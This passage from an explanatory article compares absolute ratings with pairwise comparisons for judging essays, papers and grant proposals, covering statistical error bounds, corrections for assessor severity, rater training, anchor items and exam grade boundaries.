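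An organiser who wants only the order can ignore most of this, because a comparison with a predictable result still puts the two items in the right order. If the organiser also wants to know how far apart the items are, they can pair items of similar quality, but selecting pairs adaptively in this way inflates the measured reliability.

### Many items

With more than two items, it matters how one counts the work. Suppose assessors make J judgements, spread evenly over n items of similar quality. If n is fairly large, the error variance of each item's score is about

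nσ_c² / J for ratings, and (π/4) × nσ_o² / J for comparisons

Setting the two equal gives the threshold of 1.27σ_c² again. But J comparisons require reading 2J items, twice as many as J ratings. If both groups read the same amount, comparing is better only when σ_o² is below about 0.64σ_c². If comparing doesn't sharpen perception, assessors who compare have to read about three times as much as those who rate.

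The threshold is stricter because a comparison measures an essay against another essay whose quality is also uncertain, whereas a rating measures it against a scale that everyone is assumed to share. This doesn't matter with only two essays, because the only goal is to find the difference between them.

These formulas assume that the items are close. In 2014, Shah and colleagues proved a more general result about *minimax* error, which is the error of the best possible method in the worst case. They allowed the qualities to lie anywhere between −B and B, and assumed that J is large. For ratings, the average squared error per item is exactly nσ_c²/J. For comparisons, it lies between

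0.0008κ × nσ_o² / J and (5/κ²) × nσ_o² / J

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)). This is the chance that the best possible item beats the worst possible one, multiplied by the chance that it loses.

Both formats therefore depend in the same way on the number of essays, n, and the number of judgements, J, so doubling n or J does not change which format does better. That depends on the noise in each judgement and on how far apart the items are.

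The bounds are too far apart to determine the noise levels at which one method becomes better than the other. κ can be at most ¼, and at that value the two constants are 0.0002 and 80, which differ by a factor of 400,000. σ_o² must then be less than an eightieth of σ_c² for the theorem to guarantee that comparing is better, and more than 5,000 times σ_c² for it to guarantee that rating is better. If B equals σ_o, the bounds differ by a factor of more than 500 million.

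Later papers do not close the gap. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) replaces the numbers with unspecified constants and leaves the exact boundary to future work, as does the journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and colleagues, 2016). *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee and Courtade, 2021) improves the lower bound, but its results are also exact only up to constants. The 1.27 figure is more useful in practice, although it holds only for close items and many judgements.

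The experiments on Mechanical Turk do not show whether real assessors fall above or below 1.27. Fewer errors in comparisons than in ordered scores imply only that σ_o < √2σ_c. The 2015 paper had inferred that σ_o < σ_c, which would have settled the matter in favour of comparing, but the journal version replaces this with the weaker bound. Both papers also revise some of the error rates published in 2014. The error rate for scoring city distances falls from 46 to 20 per cent, and for taglines scoring now has a slightly lower error rate than comparing.

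Shah and colleagues advise organisers to measure the noise themselves by trying both formats on a few items whose true values they know. This is sensible, but a few items won't be enough. If scores put certain pairs in the wrong order 20 per cent of the time, direct comparisons of those pairs would be wrong about 15 per cent of the time at the threshold of 1.27. An organiser would need about 900 judgements in each format to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

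### When every assessor has a private scale

So far, all the assessors have used the same scale. Wang and Shah proved in 2018 that a person's scores can carry more information than their order even when each assessor has an arbitrary scale of their own. Many researchers have believed that only the order can mean anything in that case.

Suppose there are two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores one item, and a coin toss decides which. Reviewer j gives an item of quality q the score f_j(q), where f_j can be any strictly increasing function. An opponent who knows the organiser's method may choose both functions and both qualities to defeat it. Because each reviewer sees only one item, their rankings contain no comparisons, so anyone who relies on rankings alone will pick the better item half the time.

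Choosing the item with the higher score may do no better than guessing. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two reviewers scores which item. Both qualities lie between 0 and 1, and the first reviewer reports a quality of x as x, while the second reports it as x + 1. The second reviewer's item always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time.

No other fixed rule is guaranteed to beat chance either. Any rule that doesn't always choose the higher score must choose the lower one for some pair of scores. The opponent can pick two reviewers with identical scales who give the higher of those scores to the better item and the lower to the worse. The rule then fails for at least one result of the coin toss, so it is right at most half the time.

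The solution that Wang and Shah found is to choose at random, but to favour the higher score more strongly when the gap is wide. If the two scores differ by d, the rule picks the higher one with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2

where w is an increasing function that is never negative and always below 1, such as w(d) = d/(1 + d). Whatever scales the opponent chooses, this rule is right more than half the time.

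The proof is short. Let item 1 be the better one, and let W(x) be the chance that the rule picks it when its score exceeds the other item's by x. W increases with x. Also, W(x) + W(−x) = 1, because swapping the two scores swaps the chances. Depending on the coin, item 1's lead is one of

x = f_1(q_1) − f_2(q_2)

y = f_2(q_1) − f_1(q_2)

Adding these and rearranging gives

x + y = [f_1(q_1) − f_1(q_2)] + [f_2(q_1) − f_2(q_2)]

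Each bracket is the difference between the scores one reviewer would give the two items. Both are positive, since each reviewer would score the better item higher. So x + y is positive, and x > −y. Then W(x) > W(−y) = 1 − W(y), so W(x) + W(y) > 1. The chance of being right is the average of W(x) and W(y), so it is more than ½.

As an example, let the qualities be 0.8 and 0.3, and let the reviewers again report x and x + 1.

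| Who scores the better item | Its score | The weaker item's score | Chance of picking the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1/3 |
| Second reviewer | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first row the gap is 0.5, so w is 1/3 and the rule picks the higher score two thirds of the time. The higher score is the wrong choice here, so the rule is right one third of the time. In the second row the gap is 1.5, so w is 0.6 and the rule is right 80 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is 56.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The lenient reviewer's extra point misleads in one case and helps in the other, but the gap is wider when it helps, and the rule picks the higher score more often when the gap is wider.

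Wang and Shah point out that the problem is close to an old puzzle in which two envelopes each contain a number, and someone opens one at random and has to guess whether its number is the larger. The statistician Thomas Cover showed that the guesser can be right more than half the time by drawing a random threshold and guessing "larger" if the number exceeds it. This works because the threshold sometimes lands between the two numbers, which makes the guess certain to be right. In the example above, the numbers are −0.5 and −1.5, and the threshold lands between them 13.3 per cent of the time. The gain of 6.7 percentage points is half of that.

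The result extends to longer lists. Suppose each reviewer scores a random pair from several items, and every true order is equally likely. The method starts with an order that agrees with all the reviewers' rankings. Where two neighbours in that order could swap places without contradicting any reviewer's ranking, it applies the two-item rule to scores from different reviewers. Wang and Shah proved that this method is more likely to recover the complete order than any method that uses only the rankings.

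### What the guarantee costs

The theorem disproves the claim that scores on arbitrary scales contain no more information than a ranking. It is much less useful as practical advice, partly because the gains can be tiny. If the second reviewer adds 10 points instead of one, the rule is right only 50.2 per cent of the time. Multiplying every score in the original example by 100 only changes the units, but with the same function w it lowers the success rate from 56.7 to 50.3 per cent. An organiser has to choose w to suit the likely size of the gaps, so using the rule well does require some knowledge of the scales.

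The guarantee also depends on assigning essays by coin toss, which a conference does not do when it matches papers to reviewers by expertise. In the example of Ana and Ben, the rankings do not determine the order of essays B and C. Ben gave B a 4 and Ana gave C a 6, so the rule would correctly put B first only 17 per cent of the time. Had Ana read A and B while Ben read C and D, it would have been right 89 per cent of the time. The average is 53 per cent, in line with the theorem, but it does not apply if Ben always gets the better essays.

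The method also makes decisions partly at random, so it sometimes picks the item with the lower score for no reason connected with either item. That would be difficult to explain to a rejected applicant. Organisers can't remove the randomness and keep the same guarantee, because no fixed rule offers it.

The proof also requires each reviewer's scores to agree with the ranking that reviewer would give. The guarantee still holds if the scores contain random errors. But Wang and Shah accept that people doing quick online tasks may give scores that conflict with how they would rank the items, and may find ranking easier. Their theorem is meant for careful work such as peer review.

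Finally, the method makes poor use of accurate scores. If both reviewers in the example had reported the true qualities, choosing the higher score would always have been right, while the randomised rule would have been right two times in three. Wang and Shah measured this trade-off in a simulation with qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. When both reviewers were well calibrated, the rule avoided about a quarter of the errors that guessing would make, while choosing the higher score would have avoided all of them. When one reviewer added a point to every score, the rule avoided about 9 per cent of the errors, and choosing the higher score would have avoided none.

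Comparing average scores is often more accurate than the randomised rule, even when reviewers are badly miscalibrated. Suppose 25 pairs of reviewers judge two items, of quality 0.8 and 0.3. In each pair, one reviewer reports an item's true quality, x, the other reports x + 1, and a coin toss decides who gets which item. Applying the randomised rule to each pair and taking a majority vote identifies the better item about 75 per cent of the time. Comparing the two average scores does so 99 per cent of the time, because the extra points mostly cancel.

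Wang and Shah proved that comparing average scores does not always beat guessing, however many reviewers there are. But in their counterexample, one reviewer is so generous that their scores outweigh everyone else's combined. With 50 reviewers, that person adds 1,225 points to items whose true quality is between 0 and 1. Reviewers rarely differ this much in severity, and an organiser who can assume something about those differences has better options than a method designed to work with any scale reviewers might use.

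### How many points a rating scale needs

The calculations so far assume that assessors can report any number, but most forms offer between five and ten options. Visscher, Yengo and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy*, calculated how much the number of options matters for research proposals. In their model, an assessor's impression of a proposal is its quality plus a random error, both normally distributed. The assessor reports this impression in one of k categories, with evenly spaced boundaries placed to lose the least information. The first three columns of the table give their results, and the last follows from the same model.

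| Categories | Correlation with the exact impression | Share of variance kept | Pairs of proposals that tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.798 | 64% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.958 | 92% | 24% |
| 7 | 0.976 | 95% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.987 | 97% | 14% |
| 13 | 0.992 | 98% | 11% |

A five-point scale keeps nearly all the information, and using ten points instead raises the correlation by only 3 per cent. Ties are still common when one person does the scoring, and review committees see many of them, but most are between proposals that the assessor could barely tell apart.

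The 64 per cent for two categories is the same 2/π that appeared in the comparison of two close items. In both cases, an assessor has a normally distributed impression and reports only which side of the middle it falls on. Comparisons could therefore be improved by also asking whether the better item is slightly or much better. This would allow four possible answers instead of two and, for close items, keep up to 88 per cent of the information about the gap.

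In a graded comparison, "much better" is a point on a scale, and assessors can differ over where it begins. Graded answers also do not necessarily give a better ranking. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) analyses a general model of graded comparisons without ties and argues that plain two-way choices can recover the order more accurately.

Extra points on the scale matter even less once several people have scored each proposal. Studies of grant review typically find that a single assessor's score has a reliability of 0.2 to 0.5. Visscher and colleagues use a formula that, for a reliability of one third, gives a correlation of 0.80 between true quality and the average of four assessors' scores on a five-point scale. Letting the four assessors report any number would raise the correlation to 0.82, while adding a fifth assessor on the five-point scale would raise it to 0.83. The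 researchers recommend adding assessors over redesigning the form.

The model assumes that assessors use the categories sensibly. Visscher and colleagues tested what happens if they avoid the extremes, so that the top and bottom of a five-point scale each receive 3.7 per cent of proposals instead of 10.3. The correlation fell only from 0.958 to 0.944. Crowding at one end is more harmful. A seven-point scale on which nearly everything gets a 6 or a 7 is in practice a two-point scale, and with only two categories, putting 90 per cent of items in the upper one reduces the share of variance kept from 64 to 34 per cent.

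The model also ignores differences in how severely assessors score and how widely they spread their scores. It treats each assessor's rounding as an independent error that averaging can remove. This second assumption is roughly right when assessors disagree as much as grant reviewers do. One who thinks a proposal is worth 3.4 reports a 3, another who thinks it is worth 3.6 reports a 4, and their average is about right. If all assessors perceived the same quality, they would round it the same way, and a hundred of them on a five-point scale would be no more accurate than one. A finer scale is therefore most useful when assessors agree closely.

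## Correcting ratings for differences between assessors

An organiser who distrusts assessors' scales doesn't have to give up ratings. The alternative is to estimate each assessor's scale and undo it. If assessor j follows the straight-line model, and the organiser knows a_j and b_j, then

(score − a_j) / b_j = q_i + e_ij

This correction removes differences in assessors' severity and spread, as a comparison does, but also keeps the distances between items. It does not remove pattern disagreement or occasion noise. The correction is difficult because a_j and b_j have to be estimated from the scores themselves.

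### Centring and standardising

The simplest methods look only at the assessor's own batch. Besides centring the scores on the batch average, m_j, an organiser can *standardise* them by also dividing by the standard deviation of the batch's scores, d_j:

standardised score = (score − m_j) / d_j

Centring assumes that all batches have the same average quality and that all assessors have the same spread. Standardising allows spreads to differ, but assumes that quality varies equally within every batch.

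Centring put the four essays in the order C, A, B, D. Standardising turns each marker's two scores into +1 and −1, so C ties with A and B ties with D, just as they did when Ana's and Ben's rankings counted as equal. When a batch has only two items, standardised scores give no more information than a ranking.

Standardising can still help when batches are random and scales differ a great deal. In *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*, Ding, Kamath and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 reviewers who each scored three of 100 randomly assigned papers. Ranking papers by standardised scores was considerably more accurate than ranking them by raw averages, and using each reviewer's true a_j and b_j made the errors several times smaller still. But the simulated scales were extreme, with about one reviewer in ten having less than a tenth of the average spread and one in twenty having more than three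 times the average.

On real reviews, the gain from correcting scores can be very small. Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, studied a 2023 neuroscience conference at which 589 reviewers scored 527 abstracts. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same abstract was only 0.161. It stayed below 0.19 after each reviewer's scores were centred, standardised or ranked, so differences in scale explained little of the disagreement.

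### Additive models and overlapping batches

An *additive* model makes use of the items that assessors have in common. It assumes that everyone has the same spread:

score = q_i + a_j + e_ij

The organiser chooses the values of q_i and a_j that minimise the sum of the squared errors. An essay's quality is then the average of its scores after subtracting each marker's severity, and a marker's severity is the average amount by which their scores exceed the quality of the essays they marked. According to *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015), R. A. Fisher developed the method for trials of crop treatments.

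Ana and Ben have no essay in common, so the model cannot compare them. Suppose that Eva, who has no bias, gives B a 6 and C a 5. Ben gave B a 4, so the model estimates his bias at −2. Ana gave C a 6, so the model estimates hers at +1.

| Essay | Scores | Corrected score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ben 5 | 7 | 8 |
| B | Ben 4, Eva 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | Ana 6, Eva 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | Ana 4 | 3 | 3 |

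The essays are now in the right order, but A's score is still one point too low. Ben's narrow spread lowers the best essay's score by three points, and the model adds only two to every score he gave. Because the model fits all six scores perfectly, the organiser couldn't detect this error from the data.

Ratings need overlap between assessors, just as comparisons need linking pairs. MacKay and colleagues show that the additive model has a single solution only if the assessors and items form one connected network and a convention fixes the overall level. In this network, each assessor is linked to every item they scored. If nobody knew that Eva was unbiased, the organiser might set the average severity to zero instead, which would lower all four essays by a third of a point. The order would stay the same, but an essay near the pass mark might fail. However, the additive model can score an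 essay that gets the top mark from everyone, whereas an essay that wins every comparison has no finite Bradley–Terry score.

Errors also add up along a chain of links, so several direct overlaps are much better than one long chain. The model finds the gap between A and D by adding Ben's gap between A and B, Eva's between B and C, and Ana's between C and D. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8, the error in the result has a standard deviation of 0.8√6, or 1.96. If one marker had scored both A and D, the standard deviation would be 0.8√2, or 1.13.

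### Correcting the spread as well

A *scale-and-shift* model estimates b_j as well as a_j. This requires each assessor to share at least two items of different quality with the others, and Eva shared only one with each marker. If she had marked all four essays correctly, as 8, 6, 5 and 3, the organiser could see that Ben gives 5 to an 8 and 4 to a 6, so his b_j must be 0.5 and his a_j 1. Undoing both scales would recover all four qualities exactly.

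Real scores contain errors, and dividing by a small b_j magnifies them. If Ben writes down a mark one point too high, the corrected mark will be two points too high. With only two shared essays, a slip could make his estimated spread negative, which would imply that he gives better essays lower marks.

Straight-line models also treat a score as a distance, though the step from "good" to "excellent" may be harder to climb than the step from "fair" to "good". The *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre published in 1989 and which is now common in educational testing, predicts the chance of each category instead. *DRIVE-T* (2025) sets out the standard version. In the notation used here, it is

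ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = q_i + a_j − d_t − τ_k

P(k) is the chance that the assessor gives category k, d_t is the difficulty of task t, and τ_k is the difficulty of getting k rather than k − 1. If the right-hand side equals 1 for k = 5, the assessor is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to give a 5 as a 4. Quality and severity are both in logits, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The standard version assumes that all assessors are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin consider this unrealistic (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026). Generalised versions give each assessor a *discrimination*, a multiplier for how sharply their scores respond to quality. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) tested both versions on simulated assessors who differed in discrimination. Both estimated severity correctly on average, but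 the standard version greatly overstated how well poor assessors told good work from bad.

Mignemi and colleagues add terms for an assessor's bias towards a particular person, for the influence of the person assessed just before, and for learning or fatigue during the session. These effects are real, but estimating each one requires data. One overall score cannot show whether a marker dislikes an essay or had a bad moment. Several scores from the same marker for the same essay, on different criteria, help to distinguish the two.

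### Bayesian correction

When each assessor rates only a few items, least squares treats chance variation in the ratings as differences in severity. A Bayesian model starts from an estimate of how much severity usually varies and corrects ratings only as far as the evidence justifies. According to *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014), John Platt wrote the first correction program for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference then called NIPS, in 2002. It used a form of least squares that limits extreme estimates. In 2013 Hong Ge, Max Welling and Zoubin Ghahramani turned it into a Bayesian model, and the organisers of the 2014 conference independently developed almost the same model. The people deciding on papers saw the corrected scores next to the raw ones.

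The model is additive and treats quality, severity and the remaining error as normally distributed. The organiser estimates an overall mean and three variances instead of freely fitting thousands of separate values. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the variances for 2014, from about 6,000 scores on a ten-point scale: 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for the remaining error, which they attribute to reviewers' individual opinions.

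Suppose a reviewer's four scores average one point below the conference mean. Centring would add a full point to each. If no other reviewer had seen those papers, the Bayesian model would add only

0.24 / (0.24 + (1.28 + 1.27)/4) = 0.27

because a weak or unlucky batch is a more likely explanation than a severe reviewer. Other reviewers' scores for the same papers help to separate the two. Even if the papers' true quality were known, and the reviewer's scores averaged one point below it, the correction would be just 0.43.

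The same variances show how much any correction for severity could achieve. The table gives the correlation between a paper's score and its quality when each reviewer gets four random papers and no two reviewers have more than one paper in common.

| Score used | One reviewer | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Centred | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Corrected, with every severity known exactly | 0.71 | 0.87 |

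Perfect knowledge of every reviewer's severity would only raise the correlation from 0.85 to 0.87, and a Bayesian correction has to settle for less. Centring makes the order worse. With random batches of k papers, it improves the order only when

σ_a² > (σ_w² + σ_e²) / (k − 1)

At NeurIPS, meeting this condition would have required at least 12 papers per reviewer. The condition is stricter than the earlier one for centring, which was based on squared error. Subtracting the batch average also draws the scores together, which reduces squared error without helping to pick the best papers.

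Correcting ratings can help more when assessors differ more in severity. In the 2014 paper reviews, the variance in severity was 0.19 times the variance in quality. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) found a ratio of about 0.45 when people rated the quality of reviews, and 0.78 when the raters were authors.

The Swiss National Science Foundation has a similar model for grant proposals, described in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021). The model assumes in advance that about 95 per cent of assessors are within one point of the average severity on a six-point scale. It can also include a term for each panel, but the standard version assumes that no panel is more generous than another on average. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reports that more than 91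 per cent of the possible pairs of reviewer and proposal in the Swiss process had a score. When everybody scores everything, severity is easiest to estimate but matters least, because a severe assessor lowers every average by the same amount and the order doesn't change.

### Weighting by confidence or reliability

MacKay and colleagues ask assessors to state how uncertain they are about each score. If the stated uncertainty is σ_ij, their method minimises

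Σ (score − q_i − a_j)² / σ_ij²

so a score with half the uncertainty counts four times as much. They tested it on 3,000 simulated items and 15 assessors, using a scale from 0 to 100. With two assessors per item, simple averages were wrong by about 10 points. Averaging needed more than six assessors to bring the error down to 6 points, whereas the additive model needed two or three. Confidence weights removed roughly another point.

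The simulation's conditions favoured correction. Assessors' severity varied as much as the items' quality, and even with two assessors per item, each assessor scored 400 items, enough to estimate severity very precisely. MacKay and colleagues also analysed data based on a university's competition for research funding, in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals. Two assessors scored each proposal, so each assessor scored only about eight. Simple averaging and the confidence-weighted method agreed on only five of the top ten proposals.

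The additive model halved the unexplained variation, but it had ten more values to estimate. After allowing for this, the evidence very slightly favoured simple averaging, though different starting assumptions changed which method it favoured. Even under the correction models, only the top three proposals were reasonably sure of a place in the top ten. No formula could make up for having only two scores per proposal.

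Assessors' stated confidence may not be very useful either. Ge, Welling and Ghahramani found that including it did not help their model predict held-out scores. MacKay and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives more weight to assessors who overstate their confidence. They had a better experience with a postgraduate course, where the coordinator assessed every student and so provided full overlap. The lecturers agreed that the corrected marks were fair, although this doesn't show that the marks were more accurate.

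Zahorodnii and colleagues measured each reviewer's reliability, instead of asking about it, by comparing the reviewer's scores on other papers with those papers' average scores. They then gave more weight to reviewers who were usually close to the average. This reduced the average squared error from 0.055 with simple averages to 0.046. However, they treated the average score from all of a paper's reviewers as the true score, so the method gives less weight to reviewers who disagree with the majority, whether they are well informed or careless.

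### Why correction can do harm

John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful", a remark that both Ding and colleagues and Wang and Shah quote. Langford attributed the harm to reviewers differing much less in severity than their batches of papers did in quality. Reviewers normally had at most seven papers, fewer than the 12 that centring would have needed at NeurIPS even with random batches. ICML also matched papers to reviewers by expertise, so the batches were not random.

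Langford was describing obvious methods of normalisation, and thought a more delicate one might extract a little information. Goldberg and colleagues go further, writing that models of reviewer error have performed poorly in real deployments. Their evidence includes Langford's experience, so the two verdicts are not independent. They point out that organisers seldom know the true quality of the items, and so can't easily check whether a model suits their data. The simulations in which correction works well all assume that the model is true. The 2025 results of Zahorodnii and colleagues are typical of those from real reviews, with little gained from adjusting the scales and more from weighting the reviewers.

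Nonlinear rating scales cause errors that more data won't remove. Suppose Ben agrees with Eva about weak essays but marks strong ones two points lower. If they share only weak essays, the additive model estimates no difference in severity and leaves his marks for strong essays two points too low. If they share only strong essays, it makes his marks for weak essays two points too high.

Assessors can also exploit a correction they know about. Under centring, a reviewer who gives four papers 6, 5, 5 and 4 puts the favourite one point above the batch average. Changing the 4 to a 1 lowers the average to 4.25 and puts the favourite 1.75 points above it. Correction can reveal who reviewed a paper, too. Ding and colleagues give the example of a conference that publishes its reviews and accepts a paper with a lukewarm score. Anyone who knows that one of the possible reviewers is strict can guess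 that this person reviewed the paper and that the conference adjusted their score.

Correcting for individual assessors is not enough if a whole group shares a standard. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) argues that profiles of individual reviewers may help to interpret unusually strict or lenient scores, but cannot align the criteria of different research areas. If two areas share few reviewers, there is also too little overlap to tell which area is harsher.

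An organiser can guard against some of these failures by holding back a few scores and checking whether the model predicts them better with the correction than without it. Correction is most promising when batches are large and overlap heavily, as they can in exam marking. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) points out that simple averaging gives the most accurate scores when reviewers have no biases, and any correction then only adds noise.

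### Preventing differences before scoring

Organisers can also try to give everyone the same scale from the start, usually by describing what each point means. The 2014 NeurIPS form defined a 10 as the top 5 per cent of accepted papers and an 8 as the top half, but reviewers' severities still had a standard deviation of about half a point. Such definitions only help reviewers who know what accepted papers are like, and they don't settle what makes a paper good. A sound but incremental paper and a bold but badly executed one may both get a 6. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* therefore recommends writing down each area's criteria.

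Examples can give assessors the knowledge they lack, much as learning the range of exam scores helped Hsee and colleagues' students tell strong applicants from weak ones. Assessors can also score a few common items before they start and discuss how their scores differ. As MacKay and colleagues note, this works badly when the items cover more subjects than one assessor can judge, and some differences remain however good the training is.

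*Frame-of-reference training* combines these elements. Trainees learn what good and bad performance look like on each criterion, score examples, and hear how their scores compare with those of experts. In *Rater training revisited*, an analysis of many experiments, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) found that it improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average. Much shorter training can also help. In *Grant peer review*, Sattler and colleagues (2015) showed a training video to some professors of public health. Among both novice and experienced reviewers, those who watched it used the scale more accurately and agreed more with each other than those who didn't.

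Training seems better at making assessors consistent than at making them equally severe. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Weigle (1998) compared 16 markers of English compositions before and after training. The inexperienced markers became more consistent, but differences in severity remained. In *Rater characteristics and rater bias*, Lumley and McNamara (1995) followed assessors of spoken English over about 20 months and found that their severity changed between occasions. They concluded that the effects of a training session may not last long, so organisers should repeat it before each round of judging.

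*Anchoring vignettes* measure how people's use of a rating scale differs. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced them. In that study, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did. Both groups also rated short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less political influence. Relative to their ratings of these imaginary people, the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than the Mexican respondents did.

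The same method works for essays. Suppose Ana and Ben each mark two sample essays, one of quality 4 and one of quality 7. Ana gives them 5 and 8, and Ben gives them 3 and 4.5. The organiser then records only where each real essay's score falls relative to its marker's scores for the samples.

| Essay | Marker's score | Same marker's scores for the samples | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ben 5 | 3 and 4.5 | above both |
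| B | Ben 4 | 3 and 4.5 | between |
| C | Ana 6 | 5 and 8 | between |
| D | Ana 4 | 5 and 8 | below both |

A now comes first and D last, with B and C tied. The method would work for any increasing f_j, linear or not. It assumes that each marker applies the same rule to samples as to real essays, and that all markers see the same quality in the samples. If Ben undervalues the style of a sample, every essay he marks will look better than it is. The method also doubles the work here, from two essays per marker to four. A third sample, of quality 5.5, would separate B from C, but each marker would then read five essays.

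## Tying comparisons to an absolute standard

Suppose two classes each submit three essays, and an essay needs a quality of 5 to pass. Assessors compare every pair within each class 20 times. An essay that is one point better than the other wins 15 of the 20 comparisons, and one that is two points better wins 18.

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| True qualities | 4, 3, 2 | 9, 8, 7 |
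| Best against middle | 15–5 | 15–5 |
| Middle against worst | 15–5 | 15–5 |
| Best against worst | 18–2 | 18–2 |
| Bradley–Terry scores, in logits | 1.10, 0, −1.10 | 1.10, 0, −1.10 |
| Essays that should pass | none | all three |

If one class's essays are poor and another's are excellent, but the gaps in quality between essays are the same within each class, comparing essays within each class gives the same results. Collecting more of these comparisons would not reveal the difference between the classes. If the classes were this year's pupils and last year's, the comparisons would not show that standards had changed.

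The same problem arises when people test products. Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, asked 100 people how human-like the gestures of computer-generated characters looked. Comparisons had a reliability of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for ratings on a five-point scale. But a method that produces poor gestures can easily beat one that produces very poor ones, so the researchers recommend using well-designed rating scales to find out whether the winner is any good.

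### Anchor items

An organiser can mix *anchor items*, whose quality is already known, into the comparisons. Two anchors of different quality are enough to turn logits into marks. If they have qualities q_1 and q_2 and comparison scores λ_1 and λ_2, an item with a score of λ has a quality of

q = q_1 + (q_2 − q_1) × (λ − λ_1) / (λ_2 − λ_1)

If the anchor essays have qualities of 4 and 7 and score −0.8 and 1.2 logits, then two logits equal three points of quality. An essay that scores 0.4 logits therefore has a quality of 5.8.

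If the better anchor is really a 6, two logits equal only two points. The essay at 0.4 logits should then have received 5.2, so a one-point error in the anchor made the essay's mark 0.6 points too high. The error grows further up the scale, where an essay at 2.2 logits received 8.5 instead of 7.0. The comparisons can't reveal the mistake, because the order of the essays is right either way. A third anchor could reveal it, because the three anchors would probably not lie on a straight line. But they might also be out of line because the assessors value different things from the people who marked the anchors.

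The anchor's comparison score is also uncertain, with a standard error of about half a logit after 20 comparisons. If there is only one anchor, any error in its score shifts every essay's score by the same amount. Nine times as many comparisons would cut the standard error to a third, so anchors should appear much more often than other items. Essays of known quality can also serve as examples for assessors learning a rating scale, but assessors making comparisons don't need to know which essays are the anchors.

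### Thresholds and cut-offs

If the organiser only needs to know which essays pass, one anchor is enough. The organiser adds an essay that just deserves to pass, and every essay with a higher score also passes. However, the threshold then depends on that essay's particular strengths and faults. If it has a weak argument and elegant prose, assessors who care most about prose will put it above many essays that others would pass. Using several borderline essays with different faults makes the threshold safer.

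Assessors can also say, after choosing the better essay, whether both, one or neither is acceptable. This adds a threshold, t, to the model:

P(item i is acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(λ_i − t)))

The threshold acts as an extra essay with which all the others are compared. If assessors accept an essay with a score of 0.5 about 73 per cent of the time, the odds of acceptance are about e¹, so the threshold t is 1 below the score, at −0.5. But each assessor has their own idea of what is acceptable, which brings back the differences in severity that comparing essays had removed. Differences in spread do not return, because assessors don't have to say how far an essay is from the threshold.

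A third possibility is to fit the scores first and choose a cut-off afterwards. A panel reads essays in order of their scores and decides where they stop being good enough. This takes little work, since the panel needs to read only the essays near the cut-off, but a small shift in the cut-off can affect many people. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, raising the cut-off from the average by 0.3 logits fails another 8 per cent of the essays.

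An organiser who needs marks as well as a pass list can ask for absolute ratings of a small sample and use them to fit a line that converts comparison scores into marks. Ratings of 20 essays, for example, can set the zero point and unit of the scale for a full set of 200. If the raters were all too generous, all 200 marks will be too high.

### Carrying grade boundaries from one year to the next

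Exam boards face the problem of the two classes every year. This year's paper may be easier than last year's, so the same mark may not deserve the same grade. For GCSEs and A levels, which pupils take at about 16 and 18, the boards normally set grade boundaries that keep the national share of each grade roughly constant. Critics object that this hides real improvement. Examiners also look at scripts near the proposed boundaries, but mainly to confirm the statistical evidence.

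OCR, one of the boards, tried comparisons instead in 13 pilot studies, which Research Matters' *Comparative Judgement in educational assessment* (2022) describes. Examiners compared scripts from two years, normally without seeing the marks. In the method called *simplified pairs*, each pair contains one script from each year, and most scripts appear only once. Williamson (2022), in *How are standard-maintaining activities based on Comparative Judgement affected by mismarking*, gives the formula. If this year's script has d more marks than last year's,

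log odds that this year's script wins = β_0 + β_1 × d

The two scripts are equally good when the odds are even, which happens at d = −β_0/β_1. If β_0 is −0.8 and β_1 is 0.1, this year's script needs eight more marks than last year's to be as good. This year's paper was therefore easier, and a boundary of 50 should become 58. The method needs no Bradley–Terry score for each script, because the marks already show how scripts from the same year differ and the comparisons only have to link the years.

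The pilots covered 36 grade boundaries. The boundaries estimated from comparisons ranged from 8 per cent of the paper's marks below the official boundary to 8 per cent above it, and were 1 per cent below on average. Six official boundaries fell outside the 95 per cent confidence interval, none by more than two marks. In one AS-level geography paper, for example, the interval for the A boundary was 38 to 46 marks, and the official boundary was 48.

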